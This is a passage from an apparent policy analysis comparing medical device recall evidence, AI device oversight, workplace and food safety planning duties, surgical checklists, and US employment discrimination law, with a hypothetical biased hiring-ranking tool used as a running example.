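Two studies in *JAMA* in January 2023 looked at whether problems pass from predicates to successors. In *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, Everhart and colleagues (2023) used software to extract the predicates from the public files of 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. Makers recalled 11.4% of the devices for serious or moderate problems. A device whose predicates had three or more recalls in progress was 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than one whose predicates had none (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8).

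That is a large increase, but it applies to only 0.8% of devices, or about 280. Even at the higher rate, these devices would account for roughly 60 of the 4,007 recalled devices. Banning such predicates might be sensible, but almost all recalls would still occur. Everhart and colleagues also found that devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls, so an old predicate is not a warning sign by itself.

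*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 cleared devices that had undergone class I recalls, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44.1%) had used a predicate that had also undergone a class I recall. Devices with such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to undergo a class I recall as matched devices without them (confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

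The matching makes this evidence stronger than a simple count, but it can't remove every difference between products. If one kind of pump fails often for reasons common to all such pumps, both predicate and successor will have recalls even if the successor copied nothing harmful. Eric Henry, who advises device makers at the law firm King & Spalding, raised other objections in *Expert* (2023), an article by the journalist Shawn Schmitt. A maker may have fixed the predicate's fault, or introduced it through a change after the FDA first cleared the device. Henry still advised firms to keep monitoring the predicates they cite, which is sound advice whichever explanation is right.

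*Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) followed 193 high-risk treatment devices that the FDA had approved between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, makers had issued serious recalls for 68 of them (35.2%) and at least one class I recall for 20 (10.4%). The typical recall began 2.6 years after approval, but the main studies behind the approvals had followed patients for a median of only six to nine months (Craven, 2026, *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*).

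Devices tested in better trials seemed somewhat less likely to be recalled. Class I recalls affected 33.3% of devices whose main study had no comparison group, 12.4% of those compared with patients from another time, and 6.3% of those compared with patients treated at the same time. Most other features of the devices and their trials had no clear relationship with recalls. Mooghali and colleagues conclude that regulators need to monitor devices after sale, because review beforehand cannot predict which will fail. Their study does not show that the FDA could safely drop that review, because the sample contains no devices that the agency rejected.

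### Why recalls are a poor measure of harm

Recall counts reflect detection as well as harm, as they did in the comparison by Hwang and colleagues. The Government Accountability Office's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) reports that the FDA oversaw 3,934 device recalls from fiscal years 2020 to 2024, all of them voluntary. The count therefore depends partly on how willing firms are to admit a fault.

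Recall counts leave out some harmful devices. Bayer withdrew Essure, a sterilisation implant, without a formal recall. The FDA warned doctors about power morcellators, surgical tools that can spread undetected cancer, but nobody recalled them either. Recall counts also include cases where a firm only corrected a label or updated software and the product stayed in use.

The FDA's recall grades do not always reflect how much harm a device caused. The agency gave the recall of the ASR XL hip implant its middle grade (FDA, *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*, 2011). Dubin and colleagues compare the implant with a surgical stapler that the FDA cleared in the same year. The stapler's recall received the most serious grade, although the hip implant did far more damage to public health.

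Joint replacement registries come closer to measuring harm. They record who received which hip and who needed another operation, so an analyst knows both the number of failures and the number of patients at risk. The Australian registry revealed problems with the ASR XL hip almost two years before the worldwide recall. Most devices have almost nothing comparable. The FDA relies heavily on reports from makers, hospitals and doctors, who do not report every incident and do not say how many patients used the device without trouble.

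### AI-enabled devices

Medical software with AI goes through the same system. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. It has usually put them in class II and cleared them by comparison with earlier devices. A program that looks for tumours in mammograms can reach the market because it performs much like an earlier program, even if no one has shown that the earlier program helped patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports how rarely devices cleared under this system have been tested for their effects on patients.

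Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 such devices and found that 60 (6.3%) had been recalled, several more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for cleared devices in general. Part of that difference may arise because recently cleared devices have had no time for a late recall. Estimates that account for this still show recalls concentrated early, with 3.4% of devices recalled within one year and 8.2% within five.

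Devices with no clinical validation (testing on patient data) reported in their public files had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these companies to launch early. It is at least as likely that publicly traded companies sell more units, so more users have the chance to notice a fault. These companies accounted for 53.2% of the devices but 98.7% of the recalled units.

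A later study weakens the link with validation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, of which makers had recalled 43. The raw figures look much like those of Lee and colleagues:

| Clinical study in the public file | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 7.8% |
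| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

After Ren and colleagues accounted for other features, devices with missing information had only 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study, and the plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes no difference. Their statistical method pulls weak associations towards zero, so it may understate the effect. But hardware appears to explain a good deal of the difference. Makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of standalone programs, and a scanner can break for reasons unrelated to its AI. Forty-three recalls are too few for any method to separate these influences well.

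Recalls may also catch AI failures less reliably than mechanical ones. A patient with a ruptured implant goes back to a surgeon. A program that misses a tumour produces a normal-looking report, and when the tumour is found a year later, the doctor may have no reason to suspect the software. A low recall rate for standalone programs is therefore weak evidence that they are rarely wrong.

Federal law leaves some medical software outside the FDA's authority. A program that gives a doctor recommendations is not a device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for them. The developer has to judge first whether its product qualifies, as with the AI Act's exemption for tools that don't materially influence a decision. The Congressional Research Service describes the FDA's recent changes to its guidance on such software and on wellness products as somewhat deregulatory.

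For the software it does regulate, the FDA has had to loosen the rule that a device must stay as it was when reviewed. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which a maker describes future modifications and how it will assess them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's guidance on what to include.

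Such a plan is a procedure, but the agency reviews its tests and performance requirements before the maker relies on them, whereas providers choose their own tests under Article 9 of the AI Act. Oversight is weaker after that review. In September 2025, the FDA was still asking the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, and Congress has since told the agency to report whether it needs new powers to monitor them.

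The FDA does not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI. In August 2026, it asked for comments on a discussion paper about how to regulate such devices (FDA, 2026). The law firm Covington (2026) explains that the paper would rate risk on two scales: what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and how bad the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong answer. The paper is not guidance, and the FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that it leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for all its ideas. The ideas that may need a new law are the controls after sale, which the recall studies suggest matter most.

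### Why approval can block a lawsuit

In 1996, a doctor tried to open Charles Riegel's blocked coronary artery with a balloon catheter made by Medtronic. The label warned against using the catheter in arteries as diseased as his and against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it five times, to ten atmospheres, and it burst. Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law, arguing that the company had designed, labelled and made the catheter badly.

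The catheter had premarket approval, and the 1976 law bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that this barred the couple's claims. It reasoned that approval creates federal requirements for the particular device, because the maker must build it almost exactly as the FDA approved it. The Court also reasoned that a state's injury law creates requirements, because a jury that finds a design negligent is in effect telling the maker to use another one.

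According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the ruling bars claims of strict liability, breach of implied warranty and negligence in design, testing, manufacturing, labelling and sale, to the extent that they go beyond federal requirements. A patient can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's rules, for example by departing from the approved design, and state law offers a remedy. A patient usually cannot sue if the device met the approved specification but still failed.

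Cleared devices get no such protection. In an earlier case, *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had held that the 510(k) process was "focused on equivalence, not safety" and set no requirements that could displace state law. Patients with the ASR XL could therefore sue, and in 2013 DePuy agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle thousands of claims. If the FDA had granted the hip premarket approval without finding the fault, most of those patients would have had a much weaker case.

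Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, defended this result by arguing that the FDA weighs benefits against risks, while a jury sees only the injured patient, not the people the device helped. A verdict that forced Medtronic to build a safer but less effective catheter would upset the agency's judgement. The argument is serious where the FDA knew about the alleged defect and accepted it. It is weaker where the defect emerged after approval, because the agency never weighed it. The median trial in Mooghali and colleagues' sample lasted well under a year, and recalls typically came more than two years after approval.

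The Court pointed out that makers must report new studies and serious incidents, and that the FDA must withdraw approval if it finds a device unsafe. These requirements protect future patients but do not compensate people already injured. Justice Ginsburg, the lone dissenter, found it hard to believe that Congress meant to remove the right to sue without saying so, in a law it passed because devices were hurting people. She quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who described approval and liability as two separate layers of protection, since even a thorough review can miss a danger.

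In the United States, how strictly a medical device is reviewed before sale partly determines whether its maker is liable for harm afterwards. Under the EU's product liability directive, by contrast, a maker can owe compensation even if it met every safety rule.

Nearly all AI-enabled devices are cleared rather than approved, so a patient harmed by a diagnostic program can, in principle, bring a state claim, though proving that the software caused the harm may be difficult. Requiring premarket approval for such programs would force makers to produce the clinical evidence that most now lack. But unless Congress also changed the 1976 clause, approval would shield them from most claims over errors that the evidence failed to reveal.

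## Mandatory safety plans in factories, meat plants and hospitals

Laws on factories, meat plants and hospitals make thousands of organisations manage their own hazards from day to day, whereas a medical device is reviewed by a certifier or an agency before it goes on sale. Only some states adopt such laws, and inspectors visit only some sites, so researchers can compare places with and without a duty or an inspection. These comparisons provide the best evidence that procedural duties can reduce harm, and they also show when a duty produces little more than a document.

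### Plans to use fewer toxic chemicals

Releases of toxic chemicals fell after Massachusetts passed its planning law in 1989, but they also fell in neighbouring states without one, so the law may not have caused the decline. Fourteen states adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the United States and tested whether releases changed more at plants under such rules than at other plants.

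Plants under the rules cut the total weight of their chemical releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at source, for example by using less of a chemical instead of capturing it afterwards. This makes the finding about releases more credible, because a planning duty is supposed to work by making managers look for ways to use less.

*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a Brandeis University working paper on similar state programmes, estimates that the programmes cut releases by 11.5% to 12.4%. The estimated reduction was 24% in states that adopted a programme early and 5% in states that adopted one late. Early programmes may have had longer to work. The early states may also have been pressing firms to clean up in other ways, in which case the estimates overstate the planning law's effect.

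Both studies rely on the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of releases that plants report themselves. According to the working paper, closer monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Total weight is also a crude measure of harm, because a pound of a mild solvent counts as much as a pound of a far more poisonous chemical. Even so, a reduction of around a tenth is a respectable result for a law that doesn't require any reduction.

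It is also the result Coglianese and Lazer would expect where firms can profit from what they find. For example, a plant that wastes less solvent buys less of it. Safety at work is a harder case, because an employer may pay for a machine guard while the worker gets most of the benefit.

### What California's inspectors looked for

Since July 1991, California has required every employer to have an Injury and Illness Prevention Program. The employer must tell workers about risks, survey the workplace regularly, fix the hazards it finds, train workers and investigate the causes of injuries. The rule goes further than the Massachusetts law because the employer must act on its findings, though the employer still inspects its own workplace.

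RAND, a non-profit research organisation, evaluated California's safety programme rule using several sets of injury records up to 2006. The state's inspectors must assess the programme at every visit, and they cited a breach in about 25% of inspections. In four out of five of those cases, the only breach was the lack of an adequate written programme. According to Medical Xpress' *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012), the average penalty for this was $150.

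In the remaining 5% of inspections, inspectors found that the employer had failed to train workers, deal with hazards or investigate injuries. Injury rates at those workplaces fell by more than 20% over the next two years, a drop of about one injury a year for every 100 employees. RAND found no such improvement where inspectors cited only the missing document. John Mendeloff, who led the study, called the effects "real, but not very large" and thought they were not larger mainly because inspectors often read the document and went no further.

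The 20% figure is probably somewhat too high, because inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident, and injury rates tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection. That alone would not explain why workplaces failed to improve when the only problem inspectors found was a missing document, though inspectors may have searched most thoroughly where they saw the most injuries.

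The rule did little to improve compliance among employers that inspectors had not yet visited. Employers that received a citation usually complied by the next inspection, but inspectors found breaches on first visits as often in 2007 as in 1993. RAND also found no evidence that the rule had lowered the state's rate of deaths at work.

RAND's researchers suggested that inspectors should start from the injuries and ask the employer why its programme had not prevented them. An authority examining the hypothetical ranking tool would start from the gap in the supermarket's interviews and ask why the provider's risk management had allowed it, and a complete file would not be a sufficient answer.

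Thirteen years later, the state's inspectors still had the same weakness. The California State Auditor's *The Division of Occupational Safety and Health* (2025) examined 60 case files and found that inspectors did not consistently document effective reviews of employers' programmes, or always record whether employers had fixed the hazards inspectors identified. The agency had a vacancy rate of 32%, and nearly all of the 24 managers the auditor interviewed said their offices would have inspected more sites, and more thoroughly, with enough staff.

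### Inspections chosen at random

California also chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random, which avoids the bias that arises when inspectors go where accidents have just happened. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these randomly chosen firms with 409 similar firms that the state had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals, converted from the study's logarithmic scale, are about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs. The study found no evidence that inspected firms did worse on jobs, sales or survival.

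In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said there was evidence that the reduction in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. He estimated that one inspection saves employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000. Most of that amount comes from a survey in which executives guessed the indirect costs of an injury, such as lost production. The direct saving in compensation claims was about $33,000 over five years.

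The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims rather than from the logs that firms keep for inspectors, because an inspection can make a firm record more of its injuries. Levine gives an example from the late 1980s, when the federal regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records. Afterward, the injury rates reported by very large plants more than doubled. An AI regulator that relied on providers' reports to count harm would have the same problem, because the most honest providers would look the most dangerous.

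Levine described the study to Congress as a randomised controlled trial, but the Department of Labor disagreed in its review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. The researchers did not have the list from which the state had drawn its random sample, so they chose comparison firms by matching industry, region and size. The department rated the causal evidence as moderate. It accepted that the inspections probably explain at least part of the fall in injuries, because injuries had followed similar trends in the two groups beforehand.

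A larger study of federal inspections used a true lottery to select workplaces for inspection. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, it covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces selected by the lottery had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years than those not selected. For workplaces that inspectors actually visited, the reduction was 4%, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

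The same three researchers later found a larger effect. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that each inspection under this programme led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. Part of the difference probably arises because, within the next three years, inspectors visited about a quarter of the workplaces that the lottery had passed over. Those visits make the two groups look more alike, and the 4% estimate does not correct for them. The true effect is probably between the two estimates. Johnson and colleagues also calculated that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where a visit would help most.

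Every firm in the California study, inspected or not, already had a legal duty to run a safety programme. The 9.4% gain is therefore the effect of an inspection on top of that duty. The study can't show how much the programmes achieved on their own, because it included no firms without the duty. Better programmes may not explain the whole gain, since inspectors also enforce specific rules on hazards such as falls. Levine thought that firms might have fixed the faults the inspector cited, learned something from the inspector, or become more alert.

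### Hazard plans and Salmonella limits

American meat plants have had to both write safety plans and meet a numerical limit. In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture required every meat and poultry plant to adopt a hazard analysis and critical control point (HACCP) plan. As in fish processing, each plant identifies its own hazards, sets limits, such as a maximum chilling temperature, at the steps where it can control them, and keeps records.

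The department also checked results by having its inspectors test finished products for Salmonella. A plant could fail if its share of contaminated samples was above the national average at the time the department wrote the rule. The limit for ground beef was 7.5% of samples. A plant that failed three series of tests in a row lost its inspectors and had to close, because nobody may legally sell meat that the department has not passed. The rule treated the third failure as proof that the plant's hazard plan was inadequate, whatever the plan contained.

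Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas firm that ground beef, adopted its plan in June 1998. The Fifth Circuit's *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2001) describes the tests that followed. In the first series, which began that November, 47% of samples contained Salmonella. The firm made changes and asked for more time, and in the second series the figure was 20.8%. Supreme Beef objected that its own parallel samples showed 7.5%, exactly the limit. Five weeks into the third series, the department warned the firm that it would fail again. The department was about to withdraw its inspectors when the firm sued.

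The appeal court struck down the limit in December 2001. Raw beef with Salmonella is legal to sell because ordinary cooking kills the bacteria, so the department could act only if insanitary conditions in a plant might have "rendered" the meat harmful. Supreme Beef argued that the bacteria had arrived in the beef trimmings it bought, and the department did not dispute this. Since the tests measured only the meat leaving the plant, the court concluded that the department was regulating what the firm bought, which the statute did not allow. The department could no longer close a plant for exceeding the limit, as CIDRAP News' *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001) reported. It could still act against dirty conditions inside.

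The Fifth Circuit distinguished a 1977 case in which another appeal court had upheld a rule that made processors of smoked fish heat and salt it to prevent botulism, even though the bacterial spores came in with the fish. The Fifth Circuit accepted that rule because the heating took place in the plant. On this reasoning, a regulator with such a statute may require a step that deals with contaminated raw material, but may not set a limit that forces the plant to buy cleaner material.

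Supreme Beef's results are weak evidence on whether the plan or the limit did more. The firm had its plan during both series of tests, so having a plan cannot by itself explain the fall from 47% to 20.8%. Between the two series, the firm had failed a test and received a warning. But this is one plant, and contamination varies with the supplier and the season. National figures would not separate the two effects either, because the 1996 rules introduced plans and limits together.

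After the 2001 ruling, plants kept their plans but no longer risked closure for exceeding the limit alone. This allowed a better comparison in principle, but comparing contamination before and after the ruling would show only the effect of the threat of closure, not the effect of the plans. Measuring the plans' effect would require similar plants without them, and the department had required plans everywhere.

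In 2024, the department tried a different legal route for poultry. Its proposal would have classed raw chicken and turkey as adulterated, and therefore illegal to sell, if they carried more than a set level of the Salmonella types most dangerous to people, regardless of where the bacteria came from. The department withdrew the proposal in April 2025.

The supermarket that buys the ranking tool is in much the same position as Supreme Beef. The tool is already biased when the supermarket buys it, and the supermarket can truthfully argue that it followed the instructions. Unlike a duty to operate the tool carefully, a limit on the impact ratio of its interviews would hold the supermarket responsible for that bias and give it a reason to buy a better tool.

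### A checklist that worked in a study and a mandate that didn't

Researchers have studied the World Health Organization's surgical checklist both in hospitals that chose to try it and in hospitals that a government pressed to use it. The checklist has 19 items and takes about two minutes. The surgical team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the planned operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics.

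In 2009, a team led by Alex Haynes reported on eight hospitals around the world that had introduced the checklist. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The researchers compared patients before and after the change and did not assign hospitals or patients at random, although the study is often called a trial.

Ontario told its hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each of 101 hospitals adopted the checklist (109,341 operations) with three months afterwards (106,370). Deaths within 30 days or in hospital went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, and no single hospital had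 a significant change in deaths. Reported use of the checklist never fell below 98% after June 2010.

Critics answered that the reports were wrong. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape wrote in an editorial, quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, that the checklist probably failed because "it was not actually used". A staff member, often an operating-room nurse, recorded whether the team had completed it, and nobody audited the figures.

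There is good evidence that hospitals' own reports of compliance can be very inaccurate. *When checklists work and when they don't*, by Atul Gawande, describes a British mandate after which almost every hospital reported adopting the surgical checklist, but observers saw teams follow its critical elements in only 9% of cases. Gawande is a surgeon who helped develop the checklist and wrote a book about checklists, so he has a stake in the argument, but direct observation is better evidence than a hospital's own report.

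Gawande also argued that the Ontario study was too small and too early. A fifth of the operations were eye surgery, which almost never kills anyone, and many teams would barely have started using the checklist after three months. Bryce Taylor, who had helped to run the Toronto part of the 2009 study, and three co-authors similarly argued in Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* that the many minor operations had hidden any benefit for riskier patients.

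The Ontario data weaken this objection. Among inpatients, the death rate fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, a relative drop of about 8%. Patients in the 2009 study began with about the same risk, but their death rate fell by nearly half.

Taylor and his co-authors also claimed, with "a 93% confidence level", that 70 people had died in Ontario because surgeons did not use the checklist. This misreads the p-value of 0.07, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed. That does not mean there is a 93% probability that the checklist saves lives. The evidence was weaker, with a p-value of 0.13, in the analysis that allowed for similarities between patients at the same hospital.

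Gawande is right, however, that the study cannot rule out a moderate benefit. The confidence interval for the odds of death after adoption runs from 20% lower to 3% higher. That range excludes a halving of deaths by a wide margin, but it just includes the 18% reduction found in American veterans' hospitals. The programmes that critics contrasted with Ontario's also did much more than hand out a checklist.

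| Where | What came with the checklist | Deaths after surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, 2009 study | Local leaders who wanted the change; researchers who tracked use | From 1.5% to 0.8% |
| 74 US veterans' hospitals | One day of team training | 18% lower, compared with other hospitals |
| Netherlands | Almost a year of preparation; checklists covering care until discharge | 47% lower, compared with other hospitals |
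| Scotland | Local champions, monitoring and support over several years | Flat for three years, then down about 0.06 percentage points a year |
| Ontario | Public reporting of use; no compulsory team training | From 0.71% to 0.65% |

Ontario's fall of 0.06 points took about nine months, so it was at least as fast as Scotland's average. Either Ontario's hospitals were also improving, or surgical deaths were falling in both places for other reasons.

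Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) replied in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* that their critics had hardly considered whether the checklist itself might do little. They had used the same before-and-after method as the 2009 study, which the critics accepted. Many checklist items, such as marking the site of the operation, were already routine in North American hospitals. Earlier research also suggested that even perfect medical care could not halve deaths.

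They also warned about studies that count only patients whose teams completed the checklist. Teams tend to skip it in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die, so the patients counted would do better even without the checklist. In one Dutch hospital, staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations, and deaths fell only among those patients. Urbach and colleagues think this selection probably explains much of the contrast.

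*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* describes two randomised trials that have since tested the checklist. In India, a trial with 700 patients found fewer deaths with the checklist but no change in the overall rate of complications. In Norway, a trial with 4,475 patients found fewer complications, but the researchers left out the quarter of operations in which teams had not complied. *Safety of surgery*, an assessment of the reviews that pool checklist studies, found that they consistently reported fewer deaths and complications, and rated confidence in them as "critically low". The checklist probably helps when teams use it, but nobody has measured the size of the benefit well. Ontario's published compliance rate added almost no evidence, because it was close to 100% whether or not the teams had changed what they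 did.

A Michigan project to reduce bloodstream infections from catheters in 108 intensive care units used a checklist in a way that made it harder for staff merely to tick the boxes. Peter Pronovost and his colleagues trained the staff, put the supplies on one cart and had other staff stop any clinician who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Each unit's team received its number of infections every month and its infection rate every quarter, so a unit that ticked every box without following the steps would have seen the infections in its next monthly figures. The average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. This was another before-and-after study, so the size of the effect is open to the same doubts.

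## United States employment discrimination law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court soon held employers liable for the results of their hiring methods. Unlike the rules for meat plants, the Act did not require written plans, and procedures came in later, mostly as evidence employers could use in their defence. Large employers have also reported the make-up of their workforces to the government every year since the 1960s, so researchers can check which procedures changed who got hired and promoted.

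### Griggs and the duty to justify a gap

Until 1965, Duke Power's station in Draper, North Carolina, employed Black workers only in the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other departments. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began to require anyone starting in the better-paid departments to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high school diploma. The requirements applied to everybody, but in North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case that involved the same two tests, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 6% of Black candidates.

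Willie Griggs and twelve Black colleagues sued Duke Power, and in 1971 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for them. According to Yearley (2023), in *U.S. Supreme Court Bans Discrimination in Hiring*, employers could not require qualifications that were discriminatory in effect unless they proved them necessary for the job. The Court accepted that Duke Power had not meant to discriminate but held that this did not matter. Martin, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, writes that a company could use intelligence tests only if they were "demonstrably a reasonable measure of job performance". Duke Power could not show this, because white employees without diplomas had gone on doing the same jobs well. Lawyers call this kind of claim disparate impact, as distinct from disparate treatment, which is deliberate.

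Congress wrote the disparate impact rule into Title VII in 1991, after a Supreme Court decision had weakened it. A case now has three steps. First, the applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. A court may treat a whole selection process as one practice if its parts can't be separated, which helps applicants challenge software whose parts even its developer can't separate. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that causes less disparity and serves the employer as well, but that the employer refuses to adopt.

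The hypothetical ranking tool, with its impact ratio of 0.43, would be hard to defend at the second step. The supermarket would probably argue that the tool's rankings predict managers' reviews. But in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a study that justified hiring tests by comparing scores with supervisors' rankings of existing staff, because nobody could tell what the supervisors were judging. A tool trained to predict length of service might also count as the better alternative at the third step.

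A judge decides whether the employer has a good enough reason for a disparity, and no legislature or agency sets an acceptable level in advance. Risk assessments help the employer only if they show that the tool measures ability to do the job. An applicant who proves disparate impact can get lost pay and an order to change the practice, but not the damages for distress or punitive damages available for deliberate discrimination.

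### The four-fifths rule

*Griggs* left open how large a gap must be before the employer has to justify it. In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted joint guidelines that generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio is 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths threshold. If the employer selected one fewer woman, the ratio would be 0.78, below the threshold. A single hiring decision should not matter that much. Under the guidelines, smaller gaps can still count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger gaps may not count if the numbers are small.

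| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Chance of a gap at least this large if men and women had equal prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 | About 20% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.80 | Under 0.01% |
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | About 65% |
| 20 of 1,000 | 15 of 1,000 | 0.75 | About 50% |
| 990 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 | 0.81 | Under 0.01% |

The first two employers have the same ratio, but only the second's results are strong evidence that its method disadvantages women. The third and fourth fail the rule because of differences that chance could easily produce. The last one passes, even though it rejects women at twenty times the rate of men, because the rule compares selection rates, not rejection rates.

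Courts rely more on statistical significance than on the four-fifths rule. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) note in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* that the EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Machine-learning researchers nevertheless often treat it as the legal definition of disparate impact. Chien and colleagues also say that the Supreme Court endorsed the rule in *Griggs*, but that cannot be right, because the guidelines containing the rule were issued seven years after the judgment.

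Meeting the 0.8 ratio doesn't protect an employer from liability either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test that Black candidates passed at 68% of the white rate, then offset this by promoting a larger share of Black candidates overall. The Supreme Court allowed the Black employees who had failed the test to sue, because Title VII protects each person and not only the group's total. The provider of the ranking tool could not add points to women's scores to reach 0.8, since the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting scores by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court held that New Haven had discriminated against white firefighters, and one Hispanic firefighter, when it threw out a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well. An employer worried about a gap is legally safest if it fixes the test before using it.

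### How a complaints procedure became a defence

The Supreme Court gave procedure a formal role in two sexual harassment cases decided on the same day in June 1998. Beth Ann Faragher was a lifeguard in Boca Raton, Florida, whose supervisors touched and insulted her and other women. Kimberly Ellerth sold textiles for Burlington Industries, where a manager hinted that her career depended on putting up with his advances.

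Under *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, an employer is liable when a supervisor harasses a subordinate, whether or not senior managers knew. The employer has no defence if the supervisor fired or demoted the subordinate as part of the harassment. Otherwise, it is not liable if it proves both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the subordinate unreasonably failed to use its procedures or avoid the harm in some other way.

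Having a policy was not enough for the Court. Boca Raton lost because it had never given its policy to the lifeguards. Ellerth had known about Burlington's policy but hadn't used it, so the Court sent her case back to let Burlington try the defence.

Preventing harassment is better than paying for it afterwards, and this rule gives employers more reason to set up a complaints office than they would have if they owed the same either way. But an employee whose supervisor harasses her can now go without compensation when her employer has met its duty in full. The defence also depends on employees using the procedure, and most don't. A task force led by two EEOC members reported in 2016 that about three in four people harassed at work never raise it with a supervisor, manager or union representative, and that those who do often face retaliation. Courts do not usually accept a general fear of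 retaliation as a reasonable ground for not complaining.

A year later, in *Kolstad v. American Dental Association*, the Court extended the idea to other kinds of discrimination. An employer that makes good-faith efforts to comply with Title VII generally does not owe punitive damages for a manager's actions that violated its policy.

### Edelman's theory of how employers shape the law

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar, thought that the 1998 rulings completed a process employers had begun decades earlier. Title VII does not specify what an employer must do to comply. In the 1970s and 1980s, employers filled the gap by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these from firm to firm and had a professional interest in describing them as legal protection. Once most respectable firms had them, judges began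 to treat them as evidence that an employer obeyed the law. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the meaning of the law comes partly from the organisations the law is supposed to control. It also explains symbolic compliance, since a policy that satisfies a judge protects the employer whether or not it helps employees.

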